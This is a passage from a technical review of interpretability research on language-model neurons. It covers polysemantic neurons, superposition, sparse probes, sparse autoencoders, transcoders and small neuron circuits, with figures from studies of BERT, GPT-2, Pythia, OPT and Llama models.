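| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 96% | 63% |

The word still contributes slightly more than the meaning in BERT's last layer. The decline with depth makes sense, because a model receives the same initial vector for both senses of "bank" and can only distinguish them from the context. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not entirely inherited from those initial vectors, since R is higher in the first layer than in the vectors themselves. That is true of the six next-word prediction models they checked, but in BERT, R falls from 0.78 in the initial vectors to 0.66 in the first layer, so most of the effect there could be inherited.

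Synonyms are another weak point because few words have exactly the same meaning, so the synonym pairs probably understate the effect of shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa also computed a ratio that needs no synonyms, by comparing pairs that share only a word with pairs that share both word and meaning, or neither. This ratio changed in the same way across the layers.

They then examined single neurons. Fewer than 1 percent of MLP neurons in any layer of BERT responded very differently to the two senses of a word. In GPT-2, about two thirds of the neurons that reliably detected a particular word hardly distinguished its senses, and only 0.1 percent distinguished them strongly. When the researchers held 142 neurons that responded more to one sense at their average values, GPT-2 became slightly worse at predicting sentences with that sense but predicted sentences with the other sense about as well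 as before. Doing the same to neurons that did not distinguish the senses had little effect on either. Limiting an edit of the model's knowledge to sense-specific neurons also made the edit slightly more selective, raising its score from 0.519 to 0.540.

Neurons that don't seem to encode a word's sense individually can still encode it as a group. On the Wikipedia sentences, a classifier using these neurons from GPT-2 identified the right sense 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.8 percent for the most sense-selective quarter of neurons and 88.3 percent for all neurons.

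Sparse autoencoders did not remove the problem. They are supposed to split activations into features with one meaning each, but between 18 and 36 percent of the features active on the test words responded alike to both senses of a word. A dictionary four times as large did no better. One feature responded alike to both senses of 232 of the words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, which seems doubtful because those words share no form. The feature is also active on almost half of all inputs, so it probably tracks something more general.

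They also report that word identity occupies a small set of directions, and that removing 20 of these from GPT-2 cuts the gap in similarity between same-word pairs and synonym pairs from 0.119 to 0.047. But they say similarity rose for same-word pairs and fell for synonym pairs, which should have widened the gap. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

In Ait Hou and Hwa's study, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 shared a word, though that figure applies only to test material made up of ambiguous words. Correcting for word identity reclassified between 6.5 and 10.4 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic, which they regard as a lower bound. They don't deny that superposition exists, and their design couldn't rule it out, because a neuron that recognises "bank" in every sense might also respond to an unrelated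 word such as "violin".

### What do BERT's shared coordinates have in common?

The study examined BERT's MLP neurons, while Durrani and colleagues examined output coordinates, so its figures don't apply directly to their work. But the same confusion could easily arise in their data. Many English words, such as "change", "walk" and "report", are both nouns and verbs, so a coordinate that helps to identify "change" is useful to a probe for either label. The control tasks showed that the 400 coordinates selected for part of speech in BERT hold a lot of information about word identity.

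Related labels are another ordinary reason for sharing. Singular and plural nouns appear in similar positions, so a coordinate that separates nouns from verbs can count as important for both labels. One could measure how much each cause contributes by sorting the vocabulary so that no word appears under two labels and retraining the probes. Any sharing that disappeared would have come from word forms. If the remaining sharing were mostly between similar labels, such as two kinds of noun, related properties would explain it. Sharing between labels with nothing in common would be a better sign of polysemantic coordinates, especially if changing a shared coordinate inside BERT affected how the model handled both labels.

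Superposition also doesn't easily explain the difference between BERT and XLNet. Both have 768 dimensions per layer and learned from large amounts of English text, so they should be about equally short of dimensions for their features. XLNet's features may lie closer to its coordinate axes, which would make its coordinates look more exclusive regardless of how many features each model stores. Repeating the comparison on randomly rotated activations would test this. If the rotation removed the difference, the cause would be how the features align with the axes. If XLNet's coordinates remained more exclusive, the two models would probably differ in how they arrange features relative to one another.

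## What do sparse probes and learned dictionaries find in MLP neurons?

The studies of BERT probed output coordinates, whose axes may be arbitrary, while circuits research mostly studies MLP neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches by training probes on MLP neurons and interpreting the results in terms of superposition. They limited each probe to k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1 to see how few neurons are enough to detect a feature.

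### Probes limited to a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. The features fell into ten categories, including parts of speech, verb tense, the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of source files, and facts about people, such as their occupation. Each probe was a yes-or-no classifier for one feature, so labels didn't compete for neurons as they did in the probes on BERT.

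Finding the best k neurons is hard because there are so many possible sets. One layer of the model with a billion parameters has 8,192 neurons, which gives about 92 billion sets of three. The simplest shortcut ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the feature. For a yes-or-no question, this is the Probeless ranking. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on these, and repeats until only k remain. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can prove that no other set of k would do better. To make this feasible, the researchers first narrowed each layer to 50 candidates and limited each search to a minute. The proof therefore applies only to sets drawn from those candidates, and only when the search finished in time.

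They then trained a new probe on the chosen neurons, regardless of the selection method. The table shows the average F1 score at the best layer for each model and feature.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 |
| Weights of a probe with the λ₁ penalty | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 |

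A probe on one well-chosen neuron does nearly as well as a probe on eight. Random neurons' scores are less impressive than they look, because a probe that always predicts that the feature is present gets an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of the examples have the feature, and 0.67 if half do.

These results partly answer Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a good probe can hide a poor ranking of neurons. All the selection methods scored within two points of each other and far above random selection. The search for a provably best set scored almost no higher than comparing averages, although it took 53 seconds instead of 0.3. But a high score doesn't show that the model uses the selected neurons, and a sparse probe may leave out important neurons that duplicate ones already selected.

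### Phrases in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues probed Pythia models for 21 two-token phrases, such as "social security", that mean something quite different from their separate words. They contrasted each phrase with others that shared only its first or second word. Single neurons in the early layers distinguished the phrases almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would have thought the neuron monosemantic.

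Adding the activations of three polysemantic neurons from one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. Suppose all three neurons equal 1 on "social security", and no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Two-word phrases suit this scheme because only one can end at any given token, so two are never active together.

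Such a code can represent many more phrases than there are neurons. If each phrase is represented by three neurons, and no two phrases share more than one neuron, then each phrase uses three pairs of neurons that no other phrase uses. A layer of 2,048 neurons, as in the smallest Pythia model, has about 2.1 million pairs, so it could represent almost 700,000 phrases, with each neuron responding to about a thousand of them.

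Gurnee and colleagues also show that a ReLU can recover any number of mutually exclusive features from just two dimensions. If n feature directions of length α are evenly spaced around a circle, and b is the bias, the conditions are

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)), b = −α² cos(2π/n)

As the number of features rises from five to 100, α² rises from about 1.4 to about 507, and b falls from about −0.4 to about −506. Denser packing therefore requires larger weights and more negative biases. In the Pythia models, this pattern was strongest in the first quarter of the layers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the construction gives each feature its own output neuron and other causes could produce similar weights.

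Polysemantic neurons could also result from a rotation, without any superposition. To test this, the researchers mixed the activations with random matrices and repeated the search for good single predictors. In the early layers of the billion-parameter model, the 50 best neurons predicted the phrases better than the 50 best random mixtures, which shows that the axes of the MLP neurons matter. A similar check is missing for BERT's output coordinates.

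A language model handles an enormous number of phrases and names, so Gurnee and colleagues infer that the layer has more features than neurons. This is plausible, but their experiment does not show it, because they tested only 21 phrases, far fewer than the neurons in any layer.

### Neurons for a whole context

In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one feature, usually a property of the whole text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, the programming language Go and patent documents. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other programming languages use it.

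They also tested these neurons by setting them to zero while the model ran. Zeroing one French neuron in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. Zeroing single neurons associated with facts about people had very little effect. Either other neurons carry the same facts, or these neurons only respond to facts that the model has already retrieved.

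Proving that a neuron has only one meaning is difficult. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were rare among the probe's negative examples.

If a probe needs several neurons, the cause could be superposition or a union of narrower features, as is perhaps the case with nouns in BERT. For example, an "athlete" probe might need a separate neuron for each sport. Checking which neurons are active together can help tell these cases apart, because in a union only the neuron for an athlete's sport should respond to that athlete.

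On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some simple features of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can give rare features their own neurons, but can also split a broad feature into narrower ones, with separate neurons for abbreviations and shouting in capitals, for example. Some properties were spread across many neurons. A probe for false statements kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached roughly 90 percent accuracy.

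### Dead neurons, detectors and positions

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters without using probes. These models use ReLU, so each MLP neuron either outputs exactly zero or is active, and the researchers recorded what activated it.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Removing these dead neurons can't change the model's output on that text, but a neuron that responds only to a pattern too rare to appear there would also seem dead. Dead neurons occurred only in the first half of the network. This fits poorly with the idea that early layers have too few neurons, but the dead neurons may be stuck, since a ReLU neuron that never activates receives no gradient to adjust its weights.

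Other neurons detected particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if it responded to at most five tokens, was active at least 95 percent of the time when they occurred, and was rarely active otherwise. The largest model had 5,351 detectors, mostly for variants of a single word. They covered at most 1,500 tokens in any one layer but more than 10,000 across all layers, so different layers mostly detected different tokens. More than 80 percent of the detectors wrote vectors to the residual stream that pointed away from the tokens they detected, which suggests they help remove the current word while the model prepares to predict the next one.

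Voita and colleagues think early layers can dedicate neurons to simple patterns because there are few of them, whereas Gurnee and colleagues see the most superposition in those layers. Both could be right, because the detectors are only about 0.2 percent of the largest OPT model's MLP neurons, and there are far more possible phrases than tokens.

The activity of some neurons depended on a token's position rather than its content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switched on and off over successive ranges of positions. All ten had the same pattern, shifted by different amounts, and together they covered all 2,048 positions. Voita and colleagues concluded from these patterns, without removing any neurons, that none of the ten was redundant. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no neurons with such oscillating patterns.

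These findings may not extend to BERT's MLP neurons. BERT applies layer normalisation after each block, and the OPT model with 350 million parameters is the only one of these models that does the same. That model had no dead neurons, and its neurons were less specialised in particular tokens.

### Do the same neurons recur?

Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons across models on the assumption that separately trained networks develop similar neurons for important functions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights. For each MLP neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation with any random mixture of that other model's neurons, and averaged the difference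 over four other models.

They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) qualified, compared with 1.3 percent in a Pythia model and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. The older ranking had no such baseline and didn't count how many neurons recur, but it found some of the same kinds, including neurons for position and punctuation. Other universal neurons responded to single words, letters of the alphabet or the previous token.

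Like the older ranking, this method misses features that each model spreads over a different combination of neurons. The other 95 to 99 percent of neurons may therefore still carry information that recurs across models.

Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. A similarity test would classify most of these as redundant, yet few had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons may share a common feature but respond to different rare ones. The neurons may also make partly independent errors, which the model can average out. Correlations measured on ordinary text mostly reflect common features, so deleting apparent duplicates could worsen the model's performance on rare inputs.

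In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. Universal neurons tended to stay universal, especially in deeper layers, and removing them significantly changed the models' predictions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only features that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for directions that can rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied one to the 512 MLP neurons of a transformer with a single layer. For each token, the encoder turns the vector x of neuron activations into feature strengths

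f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the feature directions, each with length 1. Together they form the dictionary, which usually has more entries than the layer has neurons. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so most strengths end up at zero. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions.

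The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If one feature with strength 1 produces the whole vector, and the autoencoder estimates that strength as f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. When λ is 0.2, the estimate is therefore 0.9.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues recorded activations for 8 billion tokens and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Of those features, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

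One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. Its direction gave substantial weight to 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers held the feature at a high value, the model produced Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output, so this is good evidence that the direction plays a role in the model's computation.

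One of the researchers scored how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the researcher couldn't suggest any meaning. In a larger automated test, the chatbot Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, with 50 percent expected by chance.

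The 4,096 features preserved most of the layer's effect. Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction increased the loss 21 percent as much as removing the activations did. With 131,072 features, this figure fell to 5.5 percent.

Some features also matched across models more closely than most neurons do. The features for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had counterparts in a second model with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92. But Bricken and colleagues chose these four because they were easy to analyse, so they may not be typical.

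### Why this is not proof of superposition

As superposition predicts, Bricken and colleagues found many more interpretable features than neurons, each active on few tokens and spread over several neurons. They also shuffled the transformer's weights before training a dictionary, as a control. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. The richer features in the trained transformer therefore depend on what it learned, not just on patterns in the text.

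But a dictionary can have more interpretable features than the layer has dimensions even without superposition. For example, a layer might have one neuron for "red" and one for "square", and receive inputs that are red, square or both.

| Input | Neurons | Penalty with 2 features | Penalty with 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square only | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

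The third feature stands for red squares and points midway between the other two. With it, the autoencoder can rebuild every input perfectly at a lower penalty, so training favours three features in two dimensions. The layer itself has only two features, which are at right angles and each align with a single neuron. A large dictionary may similarly contain combinations of features that never function as units in the network. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

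The number of features found also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of increasing size on Claude 3 Sonnet. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million features were active, but the share of inactive features also rose, from 2 to 35 to 65 percent.

Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in networks that couldn't use superposition, because only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron detects one context, the model must guess among three tokens in the other three contexts, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it detects two contexts, the model must guess between two tokens in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training on next-token prediction can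 thus favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

### Redundant features

Learned dictionaries also contain redundant features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested more than 600 sparse autoencoders of seven types, mostly on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. They ranked features by dominance, the average share of total activation a feature contributes, and treated two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as the average.

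Dominant features were also slightly harder to interpret. A language model described each feature, and a language model then used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly they activated the feature. The ranking was correct 61.8 percent of the time for the dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The difference was not significant for two of the seven types.

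*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that duplicated features tend to activate together, which can help researchers find them. Zhang and Wang describe a kind of duplicate that this check would miss. In one dictionary for a Pythia model, one feature responded to "the" and another mainly to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only 7. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its predictions. Dalvi and colleagues' clustering would also miss such pairs, because the two features' activations hardly correlate.

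Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn rather different dictionaries. Zhang and Wang cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders with different random starting weights shared only about 30 percent of their features. A dictionary can therefore contain useful directions without being the only correct list of the model's features.

### A return to neurons

Some researchers now doubt that dictionaries are needed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata instead blames architectural problems and weak tools. With architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. If changing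 the architecture alone makes this much difference, a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original network's neurons were polysemantic. Cammarata calls the broader claim about neural networks a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. This makes neurons easier to use, but it is compatible with superposition, which works best when features that share a neuron rarely occur together. In their tests, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but were about as good as trained methods at steering models.

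Goodfire also studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in these models raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. But a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on another, so this doesn't mean 92 percent of the neurons could be deleted.

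The largest dictionary projects came from Anthropic, whose interpretability team long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on December 3 that the team now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

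## Do small groups of MLP neurons carry out computations?

A neuron that is easy to describe may do little on its own, and a behaviour may depend on thousands of neurons. Several studies from 2026 therefore changed or removed MLP neurons in running models to find how few can produce a particular behaviour. This is a stricter version of the question about BERT, because the model itself, rather than a probe, must work with only the remaining neurons.

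### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to match a verb to its subject. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". Harder pairs had other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each opening they measured m, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one.

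Llama's MLP neurons are slightly more complicated than those in the original transformer. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and outputs

a = SiLU(g) · u

where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Unlike a ReLU neuron, it can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones.

The model has about 459,000 of these neurons, so removing them one at a time would be slow. Arora and colleagues instead estimated every neuron's effect at once with a method called RelP, short for relevance patching. A neuron's score is

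(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the two openings. If a neuron is at 3 on "The parents" and at 1 on "The parent", and raising it by 1 raises m by 0.2, it gets a score of 0.4. Ordinary gradients are unreliable in deep networks, so RelP computes the slope in a simplified model that treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the curved part of the SiLU as constants. The simplification affects only the scores. The tests that followed used the original model.

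In those tests, the researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit of kept neurons, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with all neurons set to their averages, and 3.6 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should bring the same ratio close to 0.

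A circuit of about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both measures. It may contain fewer distinct neurons, since the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller at the same accuracy.

Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, rather than the MLP neurons themselves. These coordinates lie on the same axes as BERT's output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of them had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of MLP neurons. They suggest this is because only the MLP neurons have a nonlinearity of their own. If so, counting output coordinates can make a computation look far more distributed than it is.

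The result is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem, because subject-verb agreement matters in almost every English sentence, and the theory of Scherlis and colleagues predicts that frequent, important features get their own dimensions. The connections between the neurons were also less sparse than the neurons. To exceed 80 percent faithfulness, the circuit needed roughly 100,000 of the connections among the top 1,000 neurons.

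### From Dallas to Austin

A second task was to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires a model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier traced these steps in one of their models using learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Their method returned 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for capitals and one for saying "Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the sixth group, for the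 general idea of a state, did not change the top answer.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and the factor for each group separately, so this shows that such groups exist but doesn't measure how much of the computation they cover. In a more systematic test of a single neuron in layer 23, scaling it by factors from 0 to 2 could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

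### Transcoder features that match neurons

Many circuit studies replace each MLP block with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at a time, but it learns to predict the MLP block's output rather than reconstruct its own input. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output.

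Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked whether these features are new units or the original neurons. A neuron also has a direction it adds to the output. Its input direction is less obvious because it has two sets of weights, one for g and one for u. A large positive activation requires g and u to both be large and positive, so the input must point along the sum of the two weight vectors. A large negative activation requires g to be positive and u negative, so the input must point along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

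They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity with the same neuron above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the transcoder. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance. Gemma 3 4B, one of the models they studied, has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

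Across 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features formed a distinct cluster. They were rare in early layers but produced about half or more of all feature activations in late ones. In the Gemma 3 family, they made up 6 percent of the late-layer dictionary in the smallest model and 37 percent in the largest. Because they were active much more often than other features, they produced 58 and 83 percent of the activations, respectively.

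Neuron features were also more stable. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for features that occurred in both.

| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
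| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only roughly doubled the number of stable features. The highest count, 22,000, is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron units, counting each sign separately. But about half of the stable features in the largest dictionary did not match a neuron, so neurons are not the only structure that reappears. Neuron features accounted for 13 to 25 percent of activations in these transcoders, far less than in the published transcoders.

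Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared how each transcoder and the real MLP block respond to small changes in their input. The overall similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features alone reached 0.05. Many of those other features had barely moved from their random starting directions. When the researchers started the encoders at the neurons' directions instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 rose from 11 to 92 percent, and the transcoder still trained well. Many different dictionaries evidently satisfy the training objective, so a feature's presence in a transcoder is weak evidence that the model uses it.

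### Where transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct the block's output more accurately than the strongest neurons alone. When the researchers kept about 50 neurons per token and added a trained linear correction, the error in the block's output was larger than with a transcoder, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs accurately therefore has little effect on the predicted next word.

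The gap was widest for two-word phrases. For 76 percent of the 1,500 phrases Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Yet probes on neurons ranked text with the phrase above text without it 98.8 percent of the time. The neurons thus carry the information, but no neuron is reserved for a single phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found the same with "social security" in the Pythia models.

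Neurons' weaker activations are also harder to interpret. In an automated test, a neuron's strongest examples were about as coherent as a transcoder feature's, but neurons did worse when the examples covered the whole range of activations. In one example, when Gemma 3 4B was prompted to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, and each also responded to other things. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity that a transcoder can resolve.

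### Finding groups without choosing a task

Arora and colleagues started from behaviours they already had in mind. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Igor Shilov and colleagues, describes a search that starts from ordinary text instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by

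|a × ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂a|

where ŷ is the model's most likely next token and a the neuron's activation on the last token of the prompt. They then recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

Next the researchers built a graph of neurons, connecting two if they appeared together on more prompts than their separate frequencies would predict. Without this correction, neurons that matter on many prompts would be linked to everything. An algorithm then divided the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the graph. The researchers repeated the division at six levels of detail, kept communities of up to 128 neurons, and set aside 17 neurons that ranked high on more than a fifth of all prompts.

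Neurons that often appear together need not do anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured damage by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an intervention:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

The sum is over all possible next tokens w, where p is the original probability of w and q is its probability after the intervention. If the model was certain of a token and the intervention cuts its probability to 50 percent, the divergence is 0.69. If the probability only falls to 82 percent, the divergence is 0.2.

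A community passed on a prompt if it met three conditions within some set of layers:

- Setting the community to zero changed the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero changed it by at most 0.2.
- Setting the community and the others to zero together changed it by at least 0.7.

The third condition excludes prompts on which the layers hardly matter, because any group of neurons would seem sufficient there. In the last two tests, the neurons that are important on many prompts stayed on.

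Thousands of communities passed the test on at least some prompts. Nine neurons determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there". Seven copy a name from earlier in the text, and eight support addition. Two neurons in layer 29 do little except make the word "fraction" less likely. A language model sorted more than 5,000 communities by function and put 42 percent under common phrases and 20 percent under suppressing a particular token. Only 3 percent concerned grammar, but they covered 15 percent of the prompts that the sorted communities explained.

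### Six neurons that vote

One community has six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After the article "an", they make words that begin with a vowel more likely. On a random sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping the six, along with four of the neurons that are important everywhere, and zeroing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median of only 0.053.

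Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts, with the rest of those layers still zeroed. The table gives some of the average divergences.

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
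| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but removing it makes little difference when the other five are present. Two well-chosen neurons do almost as well as all six, and better than the other four. The researchers call this redundant voting.

Every neuron can contribute even if no single one seems to matter. For example, suppose the model scores words beginning with a vowel 4.5 points below all other words, and each neuron adds 2 points to the vowel words' score. The probability of a vowel word is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the vowel words' lead after the neurons have added their points.

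| Votes | Lead z | Probability of a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | −4.5 | 1% |

Losing any neuron's vote takes away 2 points. The first loss barely changes the probability, because it was already close to its maximum. An experimenter who removed neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them is necessary. The real neurons are unequal, and an early one may also influence a later one, which can't be determined from the combinations alone.

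Other communities lack this redundancy. In the copying community, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, more damage than removing all six neurons did in the example with "an". The other copying neurons are in the same layer or later ones, so some may depend on this neuron's output. If so, the group works more like a sequence of steps than a sum of independent contributions, but Shilov and colleagues have not traced the connections.

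### Two kinds of redundancy

Redundant voting describes what the six "an" neurons do when the model runs. Each computes its own activation from the residual stream, rather than inheriting it from an earlier layer, and adds its own contribution. By contrast, Dalvi and colleagues' clusters in BERT showed only that output coordinates had similar activations, probably in large part because the residual stream carried values from layer to layer.

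The six neurons must be influential on many of the same prompts, or the search would not have grouped them. But their activations need not correlate highly over ordinary text, since each neuron may also respond to other things. Shilov and colleagues did not report how strongly the activations correlate, so we can't tell whether a similarity test would have found the group. Even if it had, keeping one representative and deleting the rest could have disrupted the computation. With only the neuron from layer 14, the divergence is 0.68, about ten times the value with all six.

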